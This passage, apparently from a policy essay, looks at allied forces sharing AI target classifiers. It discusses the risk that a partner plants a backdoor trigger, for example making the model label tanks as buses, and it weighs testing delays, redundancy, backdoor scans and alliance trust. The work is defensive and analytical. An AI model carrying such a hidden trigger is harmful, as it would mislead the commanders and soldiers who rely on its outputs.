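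On this view, partners have little reason to postpone sharing until the science of AI security is complete. Armed forces already know how to guard keys, restrict access and watch for intruders, and those measures would stop most of the attackers in the drone partners' threat model.

The view fits less well when the attacker is a member, because E can pass every ordinary security check. The repair also differs, because a programmer can find and replace a faulty line of code, but the only reliable way to remove a backdoor is to retrain the model.

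The same Atlantic Council work recommends redundancy, meaning secondary systems that staff have rehearsed using. Suppose, for example, that a disguise has a 10% chance of fooling any given classifier. If five drones carry five models that err independently, all five miss the tank once in 100,000 cases. If they carry the same model and see the tank from the same side, all five miss it once in ten cases. The drones average half a miss per tank either way, so the benefit of using different models is that all five rarely miss the same tank. Real models err together more often than independent ones would, so the actual benefit is smaller than in this example.

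The Atlantic Council says that complex AI systems make it hard to tell foreign interference from a malfunction. Redundancy also helps with this, because a commander with a second system can switch to it first and find out the cause later.

### What it costs to wait

American commanders in Europe put speed first. Lieutenant General Charles Costanza said his superior, General Christopher Donahue, "wants to go fast on this", according to Military Times' *How the US Army, NATO are creating a new Eastern Flank Deterrence Line* (2025). Costanza wanted to give soldiers whatever is available now, prove that it works and then expand it. The forces there also handle data with the Maven Smart System, an AI system made by the American company Palantir. The commanders have a good reason to hurry, because Russian drones are crossing into allied airspace.

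Whether a partner should skip tests to save time depends on how much better the new model is. Take the 100-day campaign again, with a 5% chance that the shared model contains a backdoor that the enemy will use. Sharing at once avoids 5,000 errors, but the expected harm from a backdoor is 5% of 100,000, which is also 5,000. A two-week test that finds half of all backdoors would reduce the expected harm by 2,500. The delay would allow 700 errors that the new model would have avoided, at 50 a day for 14 days, so the test is clearly worth running.

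If the fighting will last only ten days, the test comes too late. Using the model untested would avoid 500 errors but cause an expected 5,000, so the partners should not use it. But suppose it has started to snow, and their old model now gets only 30% of photographs right, while the shared one gets 90%. Using the shared one avoids 600 errors a day, or 6,000 in ten days, so the commanders who want to hurry are right to use it even without a test.

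The partners can often avoid the choice. They could run the new model from the first day but use it only to add warnings, such as for a tank that the old model missed, and never to change the old model's "tank" to "bus". A trigger that makes the new model label tanks as buses would then do no harm beyond that of the old model's own errors. The partners would get part of the benefit while the tests are still running.

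### When sharing strains an alliance

AI may also make cooperation harder. *Fusion on paper or in practice?* says NATO's problem is speed, integration and trust, not a shortage of sensors. Allies share data selectively and keep it in separate national systems. The Atlantic Council warns that new technology could increase friction if allies lack common infrastructure and clear standards. It wants NATO to require compatible equipment and to base trust on technical measures that allies can verify.

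Verification can also cause friction. As long as A has little reason to suspect D, most alarms from a backdoor scan of D's model will be false. If A rejects the model because of a false alarm, D may stop sharing its snow photographs, and the group loses its only source of them. But the scan is pointless if A keeps quiet about alarms to avoid offending D.

Unequal gains also strain the partnership. E gets twenty times its own data from the arrangement, while A supplies the most photographs, runs the server and would lose the most if the data leaked. A may reasonably ask for something in return, as Ukraine does with its licences. A partner that feels exploited has a reason to withhold good data, and the others could easily mistake its poor contributions for an attack.

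Delay has some benefit, because the partners can settle the terms calmly before they need each other in an emergency. A failure would do the most harm in an alliance that had settled nothing, since four governments would be accusing one another while their classifiers were down. The partners could agree in advance that an alarm will first lead to a second scan by another nation, using a different detector, and that D may watch both scans.
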